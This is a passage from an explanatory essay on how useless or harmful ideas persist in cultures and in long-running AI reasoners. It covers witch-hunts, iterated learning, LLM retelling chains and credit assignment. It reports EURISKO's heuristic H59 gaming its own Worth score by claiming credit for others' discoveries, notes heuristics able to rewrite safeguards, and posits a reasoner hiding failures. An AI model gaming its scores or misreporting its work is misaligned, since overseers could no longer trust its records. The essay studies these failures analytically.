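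All of this happened together in and around the German city of Trier around 1590. Interrogators elsewhere had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names from each suspect, but one suspect there gave 60. Longer lists could keep a hunt going. Suppose that one in every 40 people named goes on trial and names others in turn. With 20 names per suspect, each trial leads to an average of half a new trial, and the hunt dies out. With 60, each leads to one and a half, and the hunt grows until something stops it. The courts around Trier burned hundreds of people, including the university's president, who had supervised witch trials himself. The city suffered badly, but sermons and news sheets spread the story across Europe, and a local bishop wrote a well-known handbook on persecuting witches. In Holland, by contrast, people who believed in the sabbat at all tended to picture a small dance nearby,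 and hunts rarely went beyond a few executions.

Some people did promote witch-hunting on purpose. The friar Heinrich Kramer published his *Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to persuade others to hunt witches. But he mentioned the witches' sabbat only in passing, and a long lull in the trials followed. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that even Kramer didn't know which belief would spread the hunts best.

The philosopher Mary Midgley had already used the witch-hunts to argue that memetics explains nothing, because understanding the hunts requires studying what people felt and intended. Other critics say memetics just redescribes what historians already know in fancier terms. Hofhuis and Boudry accept that the hunts make no sense without the fear of the Devil, but they also claim that particular beliefs spread because they made hunts larger. Historians could test this claim by checking whether later courts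 took their questions mainly from accounts of the biggest hunts. If they did, the theory would explain something that the fear of the Devil alone does not.

So far the evidence is a handful of well-chosen cases. Hofhuis and Boudry also dismiss chance as an explanation because the beliefs look too well suited to spreading, but they don't test the history against a random-copying model, a comparison Bentley and colleagues made for pottery. Once we know which witch hunts became famous, we can easily find features that seem to explain their fame. *Comment on Boudry* (2018) makes a more modest case for memetics as a perspective historians and psychologists can sometimes use, rather than a science of its own.

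### Are people really so credulous?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that scholars greatly exaggerate how gullible people are. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that gullible listeners would have been easy to exploit, so evolution favoured people who compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh the speaker's reasons, and consider whether the speaker can be trusted. He reads the evidence as showing that most propaganda and advertising change few minds. He also argues that many popular false beliefs have little influence on how the people who hold them act, so the beliefs do those people little harm.

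The witch-hunts are a hard case for that last argument, because people acted on their beliefs with terrible results. But Mercier's general point is compatible with the model of remedies, in which patients are not especially gullible. Each tries a remedy that other people use and drops it if it doesn't seem to help. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* also treats bad medicine as an anomaly, since what people learn from their culture is generally reliable in other areas of life. Useless beliefs probably survive best where results are slow or depend partly on luck, or where nobody can tell what caused them.

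### What remains with one mind

All these authors write about populations, so applying their explanations to a reasoner working alone is an inference that none of them makes.

Copying prestigious people requires other people. A lone reasoner may read what famous experts have written, but their fame would explain only how an idea got into its notes, not why it spread there. The explanation of falling birth rates also doesn't apply to a lone reasoner, because it depends on people learning from others who are not their parents.

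Even a single reasoner can keep bad rules because testing them takes time. Suppose one in ten of its rules is bad, each use of a bad rule wastes two minutes, and testing a rule takes ten minutes. Using an untested rule then wastes 0.2 minutes on average, so testing a rule saves time overall only if the reasoner will use it more than 50 times. The reasoner would be sensible to leave its rarely used rules untested, even though a tenth of them are bad.

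A single mind has an advantage over a crowd because it gets all the benefit of testing a rule it uses often. If 50 villagers each use a rule once, none of them has enough to gain from testing it, but one reasoner that uses the rule 50 times would gain just enough to make up for the effort. The ideas a reasoner uses most are therefore most worth checking, which should work against bad ideas that become common. This assumes the reasoner tracks how often it uses each rule and can test it properly. Some rules will be like kayak designs, with too few cases and too much luck for any practical test to show whether they work.

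Failed remedies stay on display longer because they have to be repeated, and this cause of spread also needs only one mind. Suppose ten databases develop the same fault. A reasoner adds a missing index to five of them, which fixes the fault permanently, and restarts the other five, which helps only until the next morning. If it restarts those five every day, then after 30 days its logs contain 5 records of the cure and 150 of the restart. If an eleventh database then slows down and the reasoner copies a record picked at random, it will choose the restart 97 per cent of the time. The cure is recorded less often because it removes the need to use it again, as does a remedy that prevents relapse. The reasoner is treating something other than itself, but this makes no difference, since the same is true of people who treat their horses.

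The reasoner could avoid this more easily than the patients can. It can see in its own logs that the restarted databases failed again and the others didn't, a kind of comparison onlookers in the model can't make. It could also try each known fix equally often, however many records each has. Giving up sooner is less reliable, because if the reasoner abandoned the restart after three attempts on each database, the logs would still contain 15 records of it and only 5 of the cure.

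Part of the explanation for the witch-hunts also applies to a single mind. It doesn't have other towns to spread news of a big hunt, but one suspect can still lead to several more. An AI that looks for fraud might treat any firm that does business with a suspect as a suspect too, and so keep finding more without outside encouragement. Like the courts around Trier, it could also take the growing number of suspects as proof that the problem was serious.

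Mercier's defence may be weaker inside a single mind, because the vigilance he describes is directed at other people. In an experiment that he and Emmanuel Trouche published with colleagues in 2016, people solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. The researchers later showed them some of their own arguments as if another participant had written them. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. People can apparently find faults in their own reasoning but often don't look for them. An AI might be similarly lenient when it reads its own old notes, though the experiment tested only people.

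### Does a harmful idea go down with its host?

An idea that can't leave the mind that holds it lasts only as long as that mind does. This seems to favour harmless ideas, and it is the strongest reason to doubt that lessons from culture apply to a lone reasoner. Even in culture, an idea that harms its host spreads somewhat less as a result. Richerson and Boyd's example is drinking and driving, a habit that kills some of the people others might have copied it from.

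Biologists have studied the same question in parasites. Parasites that pass only from parent to offspring need their host to survive and reproduce, so on the simplest theory they should evolve to do less harm (*The adaptive evolution of virulence*). *Vertical and horizontal transmission of plant viruses* (García-Ordóñez and Pagán, 2024) describes a theory that makes the same prediction and also predicts that viruses that spread between unrelated plants will become more harmful. *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* supports the first prediction with an experiment in which a virus passed from parent plants to their offspring became milder and the plants became more resistant to it.

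Selection can make a plant virus milder only if there are many plants. Those with a milder virus leave more offspring, so that virus becomes more common in the next generation. If there were only one plant, a deadly virus would die with it and no milder one would take over. The same should be true of a single AI with no rivals to replace it, although no biologist makes this comparison. A harmful idea might ruin the AI and disappear with it, but that wouldn't make the AI's ideas harmless beforehand. Developers could create this kind of selection by running many AIs and replacing those that did badly, if they could measure success reliably.

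Even then, ideas within each AI would probably compete much faster than the developers replaced the AIs, so an idea with a small daily advantage could become far more common than its rivals between yearly reviews. Competition inside the host matters for parasites too. *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* lists it as one factor in how harmful a pathogen becomes. *Narrow Bottlenecks Affect Pea Seedborne Mosaic Virus Populations during Vertical Seed Transmission* describes a model by Bergstrom and colleagues in which viruses passed from parent to offspring evolve to be milder, mainly because the variants compete less within each host. This effect is strongest when only one or two virus particles start each new infection. A long-running reasoner is closer to the opposite case, since its notes may compete for a place in its context for years without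 a reset.

Ideas may not stay in one mind. An AI's habits can spread to other models if a developer trains those models on the AI's records. Similarly, nearly all parasites that pass from parent to offspring can also spread in other ways, according to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*.

A lone reasoner is better protected by its ability, which a plant lacks, to notice harm and change its mind. Places that had suffered a large witch-hunt seldom had another, and Hofhuis and Boudry report that Trier's own records from a few decades later express anguish about its hunt. But the people there had hundreds of deaths to learn from. A database that needs restarting every morning does so little damage each day that a reasoner might never ask why it needs restarting.

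## Are ideas copied, or thought up again each time?

A reasoner that notices a bad rule can delete it. Whether the rule comes back after that depends on whether the reasoner was copying it or thinking it up again each time. Scholars of human culture disagree about whether ideas spread by copying or are thought up again by each person.

### Sperber's attractors

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber thinks copying explains much less of culture than memeticists suppose. In *Cultural Attractors* (2011), he points out that *Little Red Riding Hood* is still recognisably the same tale after centuries of retelling, even though people change a story a little nearly every time they tell it. He argues that these changes tend to cancel out, instead of adding up until nothing of the original is left, because people tend to change the story back towards a version that suits the human mind. He calls such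 a version an attractor. For example, if one teller drops the happy ending, a later one is likely to put it back.

He uses the same tale to separate attraction from selection. Suppose someone has heard only a version that ends when the wolf eats the girl. If they never retell it, that version loses out through selection. If they retell it and add a rescue, the change comes from attraction. In the Price equation, the lost version counts in the selection term and the added rescue in the transmission term.

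An idea can also be an attractor because it works. In Sperber's example of the bow and arrow, young hunters wanted to shoot well more than they wanted to imitate their elders, and since there are only a few ways to make a good bow, they kept arriving at similar ones. An AI that repeatedly decides to back up files before changing them may likewise reach the same decision each time because it is the right one.

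Sperber leaves out printing and message forwarding, which make exact copies. An AI can likewise copy a line from a file exactly, but one that runs for a long time also condenses its notes, rewords its plans and infers rules from its logs, all of which involve reconstruction.

A little evidence suggests that attraction works much the same way within one mind as across many. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* mentions an experiment that ran some chains of recall within one person and others across several people, and found largely the same biases in both. In the paper's own data, though, errors were more alike within one person than between people, so one mind may have stronger or more particular biases than a group.

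### Can selection still work?

Sperber and like-minded anthropologists went on to argue that attractors overwhelm the effects of selection. In reply, Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accepted for the sake of argument that people reconstruct ideas inaccurately, and used three mathematical models to show that selection could still determine which ideas became common.

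In the first model, each person's belief is a number between 0 and 1. Someone at 0 thinks the Moon is a conscious being with moods, and someone at 1 thinks it is a lump of rock. In-between beliefs, such as that the Moon is conscious only on Tuesdays, are hard to hold on to, so learners shift whatever they hear towards the nearer end. In Henrich and Boyd's simulation, the shift covers half the remaining distance each time. Learners also prefer, by up to 5 per cent, to learn from people with higher numbers.

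Within a few rounds nearly everyone is close to 0 or 1. The attractors then have little further effect, and the weak preference determines which of the two camps grows. If 40 per cent of people start in the camp at 1, a 5 per cent advantage takes that camp to 99 per cent in about 100 rounds. So strong attraction can make ideas behave more like Dawkins's replicators, because it turns a continuous range of variants into a few distinct types. This requires at least two attractors, because with only one, everybody ends up in the same place and there are no differences left for selection to act on.

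The second model deals with plain error. Suppose there are two possible beliefs and learners misread other people's beliefs 20 per cent of the time. If each learner copies one person, a belief held by 90 per cent of people falls to 74 per cent in one round and 64 per cent in the next, on its way to an even split. If everyone starts with the same belief and each learner instead observes ten people and adopts whatever seems most common, only about 2 per cent of learners adopt the other belief. A reasoner could protect its ideas in the same way by reading ten old records before settling on a rule. This would protect any common rule, good or bad. For example, the reasoner that kept restarting its databases would find restarts in nearly all ten records.

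The third model is about skills. Everyone tries to copy the best performer, and most do worse, but a few do better by luck. The average skill changes each round by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, *β* is how much the copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners. If *α* is twice *β*, skill improves only with five or more learners. A reasoner that rewrites a procedure once has an *N* of 1, so at this ratio its procedures would get steadily worse. It could reverse the decline by writing five versions each time and keeping the best, provided it could tell which was best.

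*Defining and explaining culture* (2008), which gives Sperber's side, attributes much of the dispute to each camp misreading the other, but says a real disagreement remains about the role of attraction. People probably both copy ideas and think them up again, and how much each process matters will vary by idea.

### Deleting an idea that keeps coming back

Correcting an AI by deleting an idea may not work for long if the AI readily thinks of the idea again. If an AI has a 10 per cent chance each day of re-deriving a deleted rule, there is a 96 per cent chance that the rule will be back within 30 days. An administrator could wipe the AI's notes every month and still find the rule there most of the time. To remove it for good, the administrator would have to change whatever leads the AI to it.

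Good rules that the model would never have thought of have the opposite problem, because they survive only if they are copied accurately. If a developer writes an unusual instruction into the notes, such as never to contact customers on a Friday, the model could lose it permanently by carelessly leaving it out of a single summary.

### What a chain of learners ends up believing

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens when every idea has to be inferred afresh. They were interested in language, which children learn from people who were once learners themselves. In their model, each learner sees only data produced by the previous learner, chooses a hypothesis to explain it, and produces new data for the next learner.

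Each learner begins with a prior, which is how likely it considers each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Griffiths and Kalish use the term for everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits and knowledge from elsewhere. For a language model, it would include everything the model learned in training. The learner updates the prior with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Finally, the learner picks a hypothesis at random according to these updated probabilities, so it picks a hypothesis with an 80 per cent probability eight times in ten. We can call such a learner a sampler.

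Griffiths and Kalish proved that in a chain of samplers, the chance that a learner holds any given hypothesis eventually settles at that hypothesis's prior probability. What the first learner saw makes no difference in the end, because it affects the chain only once while the prior affects every step. If learners at some step hold each hypothesis *h* with its prior probability P(*h*), they will produce data *d* with probabilities P(*d*), just as the next learner expects. The chance that the next learner picks *h* is the sum of P(*h* | *d*) × P(*d*) over all possible data, which is P(*h*) again. So once a chain reaches the prior, it stays there. A standard result about such chains shows that they also reach the prior from any starting point, as long as every hypothesis can eventually give way to every other.

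Suppose the billing reasoner has two explanations for failing tests: timing glitches, with a prior of 0.7, and real faults, with a prior of 0.3. Each night it forgets everything except one remark in its notes, and 65 per cent of these remarks support what the reasoner believed at the time. A remark that points to glitches raises the probability of glitches to 0.455 / (0.455 + 0.105), or 81 per cent. A remark that points to faults lowers it to 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.195), or 56 per cent.

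If the reasoner is a sampler and believed in glitches yesterday, the chance that it believes in them today is 0.65 × 0.81 + 0.35 × 0.56, or about 72 per cent. If it believed in faults yesterday, the chance is about 65 per cent. Even if every failure is a real fault, a reasoner that starts out certain of faults has a 65 per cent chance of believing in glitches after one night. The chance rises to nearly 70 per cent after two nights and stays there.

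More accurate notes would slow this down, but only perfect copying would preserve the original belief. If remarks matched the reasoner's beliefs 99 per cent of the time, a chain that started with faults would be about halfway to 70/30 after 14 nights and almost all the way after 100.

A reasoner that always picks the likelier explanation does worse. Even after a remark that points to faults, the probability of glitches is still 56 per cent, so the reasoner believes in glitches from the first night onwards and never changes its mind. This turns a 70 per cent preference for glitches into a certainty. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* likewise notes that learners of this sort can amplify weak biases. The effect depends on how noisy the remarks are. If they were right 75 per cent of the time, a remark pointing to faults would lower the probability of glitches to 44 per cent and the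 reasoner would switch. In the long run, it would then spend half its time on each explanation, regardless of which one is true.

### Letting the world back in

Now suppose the reasoner also investigates one failure a day, and the result points to the true cause 65 per cent of the time. The table assumes the failures are really faults, and shows how often, in the long run, the reasoner wrongly believes they are glitches.

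| What the reasoner goes on each day | Sampler | Always picks the likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's remark | 70% | 100% |
| Yesterday's remark and one new result | 65% | 72% |
| Every result so far | falls towards 0% | falls towards 0% |

One new result a day helps little, because the reasoner forgets earlier results and goes back to its prior every morning. If it kept its results, then after 20 days about 13 would point to faults and 7 to glitches, making faults about 18 times as likely as glitches despite the prior. So a long-running reasoner should keep a tally of its evidence as well as its conclusions.

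A large group can get the same benefit without anyone keeping a tally. *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which each person picks someone from the previous generation at random, and is more likely to adopt that person's belief if it fits some new evidence. In a very large population, the share of people who hold each belief comes to match the probability that Bayes' rule would give it based on all the evidence anyone has seen, because the belief's popularity already reflects the earlier evidence. Hardy and colleagues tested the model with 600 people, who classified imaginary gemstones over ten generations, and it described a substantial proportion of the data well.

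A reasoner with many notes could work in the same way, and ideas would then be popular for good reason. But this requires evidence that is independent of the ideas it tests. The nightly logs were not independent, because the rerun script affected what went into them.

### Chains of language models

Researchers have run many chains in which a language model rewrites a text, a fresh copy of the model rewrites the result, and so on. When every step uses the same model, the chain resembles a single reasoner repeatedly condensing its own notes without remembering the originals.

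In an early study, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT retell stories that psychologists had used with people. People who retell stories tend to keep negative details over positive ones, social details over others, and details that fit stereotypes. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that language models show many of the same biases. The result can depend on what researchers measure. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which of the original details survived. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also counted newly invented details, and found that ChatGPT kept the overall emotion of a story stable. A model may keep a story's negative details and also add positive ones that balance them.

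Perez, Kovač and colleagues (*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, 2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models, starting from 20 different texts. They estimated attractors by fitting a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the starting text. A flat line means the starting text makes no difference, so attraction is at its maximum. Rude and hateful language had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to almost nothing. Attraction was weakest when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. A reasoner that rewords a rule should therefore distort it less than one that uses the rule as a starting point for new ideas.

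Testing a single step can also be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B was producing much less. The method also relies on a straight line, which can reveal at most one attractor, yet with both Llama models the positivity of the texts settled into two separate groups. In Henrich and Boyd's first model, selection can take over only after this kind of split.

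Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They gave it a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries and told it to pass on the important parts, 100 times in a row. By the end, the story was about 50 words long. About 9 of the 26 details they tracked survived on average, and nearly all of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain. Quotations and percentages had half-lives of one to three steps, and hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step.

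Some of this loss follows from the researchers' instructions, which required the model to choose what was important. The loss is still worrying in an AI's notes, because a later reader needs hedges and sources to judge a claim.

Shortening can't so easily explain changes in certainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short passage on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely sure. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps they had all moved to around 4.4, with 0.6 points between the highest and the lowest. We would expect this from the theorem if the model is biased towards a particular level of confidence. So after enough rewriting, a reasoner's notes may express a wild guess and a well-tested result with about the same confidence.

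Disagreement was also poorly preserved. When a text set out three views on data privacy, the final versions kept an average of 0.9 of them, and many presented the topic as a tidy framework instead of a dispute between people.

Images drift too, as Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) found in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. They had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture, for 100 rounds. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room. Across 700 runs from 100 different prompts, the results fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. The number of groups depends on the sorting method, which gave more when Hintze and colleagues analysed parts of the data separately, but the pictures do look strikingly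 alike. The amount of change per round levelled off after about 20 rounds. Changing the model that wrote the descriptions affected the drift much more than changing the one that drew the pictures.

All these results broadly fit the theorem, but they don't show that language models are samplers in the theorem's sense. Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that the models have priors like people's. The chains also had no way to check a text against the world. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) points out that earlier work with model chains had not measured how well the chains pass on knowledge of a task whose rules are known. Experiments on retelling news stories therefore tell us fairly little about a reasoner that can run its code and see whether it works.

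Models can also favour certain content when they choose between texts, which is selection in Sperber's sense. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that language models picked items described in a language model's prose more often than people did. A reasoner choosing between a developer's note and its own might likewise prefer its own.

### Suiting the mind or spreading by itself

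An idea that merely suits a mind's bias can look just like a self-propagating one, because both keep turning up. They differ in what happens after the mind stops holding the idea. In the worked example, the sampler believes in glitches 70 per cent of the time, but believing in them one day raises the chance of believing in them the next by only about 8 percentage points, from 65 to 72 per cent after rounding. The quantity we called *m*, the further use that each use causes, is therefore about 0.08, and the prior accounts for nearly all of the belief's success.

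Now suppose that believing in glitches also leads the reasoner to hide failures. Its remarks then support glitches 90 per cent of the time instead of 65, and it doesn't allow for this when it reads them. This effect of the belief raises the long-run figure from 70 to 75 per cent. Most of the belief's popularity would still be due to bias, and stopping the reasoner from hiding failures would only bring the figure back down to 70 per cent.

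Comparing fresh instances with and without the note could help show how much a real AI copies an idea and how much it thinks the idea up again, especially if some instances ran on a different model. Perez and colleagues found that some attractors lie in different places for different models, so an idea that only suits one model's leanings should come up less often in another. If every model keeps arriving at an idea, they may have learned the same bias from similar training data, or the idea may be true.

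## How can a worthless rule collect credit it has not earned?

Many AI systems keep a score for each rule, raise it when the work goes well, and use high-scoring rules more often. This makes good rules common when the scores are accurate, but it spreads a worthless rule just as fast if that rule gets a high score. The hard part is credit assignment, or deciding which rule, step or belief deserves credit for a good result, because a lot usually happens before the result and much of it makes no difference.

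### EURISKO and rule H59

The clearest recorded case is EURISKO, a program that Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat built to discover new concepts, along with new heuristics (rules of thumb) for discovering more of them. It stored each concept as a unit with named slots (Lenat 1983, *EURISKO*). The Worth slot held a number from 0 to 1,000, and the MyCreator slot held the name of the person who had typed in the unit or the heuristic that had produced it. Heuristics were units too, so they had Worth scores and could change one another.

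EURISKO's tasks included designing fleets for a war game called Traveller. Energy guns started with a Worth score of 500. Simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make these guns harmless, so ships that relied on them kept losing and the score fell to 100. EURISKO also kept a separate score for how useful the concept had been to its own research. That score fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and found nothing of interest. The scores affected what the program did next, because when several heuristics applied and were otherwise equal, it preferred the one with the highest Worth.

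One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. Close monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture with a high score appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Suppose a heuristic's score is the average worth of the conjectures that list it as a discoverer. A heuristic that produces one conjecture worth 900 and two worth 300 scores 500. H59 adds its name only to conjectures already worth a lot, say 900 or more, so it scores at least 900. It therefore outranks heuristics that have to try things before anyone knows how they will turn out. H59 also fits the definition of a self-propagating idea, because adding its name raised its score, and a higher score made EURISKO more likely to use it again.

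Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard he put there. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This stops a rule from changing the scoring, but a rule can still get undeserved credit from a mistake in the scoring.

The journalist George Johnson (1984) reports an even simpler case in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. Some heuristics did little except trigger themselves again, which trapped the program in an infinite loop. Each use of such a heuristic causes at least one more, so *m* is at least 1 and the loop runs until something interrupts it. EURISKO kept records of how long its functions normally took, partly to detect such loops.

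EURISKO also removed some bad rules without help. A heuristic called H12 had worked well, so the program made a looser version by changing "and" to "or" in the test for when it might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but turned out to be truly relevant no more often. EURISKO detected this, deleted the new version, and kept a rule against making that change. It could do so because it could compare the test's results with what happened afterwards. It couldn't check H59 this way because H59 altered the record of who had discovered what.

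In another case, during an experiment that Lenat called ill-advised, a heuristic appeared stating that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily, it was one of the first heuristics EURISKO deleted.

### How far can we trust the story?

EURISKO became famous because its fleets won the national Traveller tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. But Lenat did much of the selecting himself. After every 12 hours or so of running time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the first win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to the program.

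Lenat also kept the source code private, so for decades nobody else could check what the program did. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a web page by one of the people who found the code, describes EURISKO and its predecessor as having "grand claims but few eyewitnesses". The code turned up in an archive of old Stanford files in November 2023, after Lenat's death, and another enthusiast has since run it almost unchanged. This shows that the program exists and works, but it doesn't confirm the discoveries Lenat reported.

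These doubts matter more for the victories than for H59. Lenat had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing failure, and the failure didn't require a clever program, since any heuristic that could write to the list of discoverers could have done the same. Still, the evidence is one man's anecdote. In Johnson's slightly different version, which probably also came from Lenat, the heuristic writes its name in the MyCreator slots of the best concepts. The story is good evidence that a rule can collect credit in this way, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

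### How an idle rule gets paid

H59 had to alter a record to get credit, but a rule can also get credit just by being active at the right moment. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) trace this weakness to the way some programs share out rewards. They name both EURISKO and computer scientist John Holland's learning classifier systems.

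A classifier is a rule with a condition and an action, such as "if you see food, grab it". Each has a strength, which works like a bank balance. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber explain in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* how Holland's system updates these strengths. Every rule whose condition holds bids an amount based on its strength, and the highest bidders act. They pay their bids to the rules that were active one step earlier, which set up the situation. When the system achieves something useful, the reward goes to the rules active at that moment. Holland called this the bucket brigade because payment passes back along the chain of rules, like buckets along a line of people at a fire.

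Suppose a robot needs three rules to reach some food. The first takes it through a door, the second down a corridor, and the third grabs the food and earns a reward of 100. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. The first rule's bid leaves the system, because no rule acted before it.

| Strength | Door rule | Corridor rule | Food rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
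| After one run | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| After two runs | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| After three runs | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |
| In the long run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the first run, only the food rule gains. In the second, the food rule bids 19 instead of 10, so the corridor rule gains as well, and in the third a little of the gain reaches the door rule. Eventually all three have the same strength, although only the food rule ever receives the reward directly. The method is meant to do this, because a rule that opens a door deserves credit for food that the robot finds later.

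Now add a useless rule that becomes active whenever the robot sees food. In Holland's system several rules can be active at once, and they usually share the reward. The useless rule bids 10 in its first run and, if the reward is shared equally, receives 50. Its strength rises to 500, where its bid equals its income. The food rule also ends up at 500, half its previous strength, although it alone still produces the reward.

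The new rule can gain strength even if it does harm. Suppose it makes the robot drop some of the food, so that the reward falls from 100 to 80. The two rules then get 40 each, and each settles at a strength of 400, which is four times what the harmful rule started with. Baum and Durdanovic compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared pasture because each gains from grazing one more animal.

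Geneticists call a similar problem hitchhiking. A gene variant that does nothing can become common because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome, so offspring tend to inherit both. Sexual reproduction reshuffles chromosomes and eventually separates the two, after which the idle variant no longer benefits. An idle rule can likewise spread as long as it always appears alongside a useful one. Withholding one rule at random, as in the coin-toss test we described for the billing reasoner, separates the two rules, as reshuffling separates the variants. The same problem affects AI agents that score each stored skill by the success rate of the tasks it appears in.

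### Making rules pay their way

Baum and Durdanovic's program, Hayek, solves this by letting only one rule at a time own the right to act. It auctions this right at every step. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, collects any reward, and then sells to the next winner. These sales can't create money, and a rule can keep the right by outbidding the others. An idle rule can't profit on its own, because it adds no value to the situation between buying and selling. Under such a system, H59 could not have added itself to the list of discoverers without paying.

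They tested these principles by breaking them. When rules could create money, the system learned to do that instead of solving the problems. When money leaked away too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random rules. In another test, they picked each auction's winner at random, weighted by bid size, as some researchers on classifier systems had recommended. With that change, the system never got past copying stacks of six coloured blocks, while the full system could solve almost all puzzles with stacks of 200.

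The experiments support the principles, but the system was fragile. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version of Hayek and found that it typically got stuck at stacks of five blocks. When they gave it five rules that together solve the puzzle at any size, it reached stacks of 30. When they then allowed new rules to appear, it became much slower, probably because the new rules always won the auctions and disrupted the solution.

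Hayek also solved a simple maze, but its solution included a wasted step that still got paid. The robot started on the left or the right and had one bit of memory to record which side it had come from. On the left-hand route, when the memory began at 0, one rule changed it to 1, the next moved the robot north, and a third changed it back to 0. The first change was pointless on this route, but the rule for moving north worked only when the memory was at 1, so it had to buy its turn from the rule that made the change. A market can keep paying for a pointless step if other rules have come to depend on it.

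*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a later design in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Its designers proved that the system behaves in the best possible way once it reaches an equilibrium, where no bidder could do better by changing only its own bid. However, a real system may never reach this equilibrium.

Another approach is to judge rules by accuracy instead of by how much they earn. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, explains that modern classifier systems do this, following a design called XCS. Broadly, a rule scores well if it predicts its reward correctly. Suppose an idle rule is active in every run, and 40 per cent of runs earn 100 while the rest earn nothing. Its best estimate of the average reward is 40, which is 60 too low when a run succeeds and 40 too high when it fails. A rule that is active only when food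 is within reach can correctly predict 100. Judging by accuracy therefore exposes an idle rule that is active in every run, but not one that is active only when success is already certain. H59 would have scored very well by this measure.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revives the auction with language models. The agents all use the same model but have different instructions. Each has a condition for waking up, a fixed bid and some wealth, and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Agents also pay rent, and the system removes any whose wealth falls below zero. A new agent gets a bid slightly higher than its rivals', so that it wins at least once and the system can test it.

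Suppose an idle newcomer buys its turn for 82 and the next agent pays it 80, which is what that agent would have paid anyway. If rent is 1, the newcomer loses 3 on each task. With a starting wealth of 20, it would go bankrupt after seven tasks. It would last much longer in a system with no rent and smaller differences between bids.

The results are encouraging but mixed. On a set of maths problems, a population of agents with short output limits rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent correct in its best run, but averaged only 43.9 per cent across runs. A single unrestricted agent scored 51.9 per cent. On questions about company accounts, the population averaged 52.5 per cent, against 45.0 for the single agent. That average fell to 48.0 without the auctions and to 26.0 when the system stopped introducing new agents based on the ones that had failed, so replacing failures seems to have mattered more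 than the auctions. In one chip-design run, two new agents soon went bankrupt because they didn't earn enough to cover their rent, which is how the system is supposed to work. Planting an agent known to be idle would test this more directly.

### OpenAI's goblins

Developers also assign credit when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this gave the company's models a strange habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

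The investigators found the first clue when they checked which users were seeing mentions of goblins. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of these, Nerdy, included an instruction to be playful. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

OpenAI then compared training answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words. If the words had made no difference to the scores, we would expect about half.

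Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some of the model's answers became examples to imitate in later training, which strengthened the habit. A search of such examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The investigators also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

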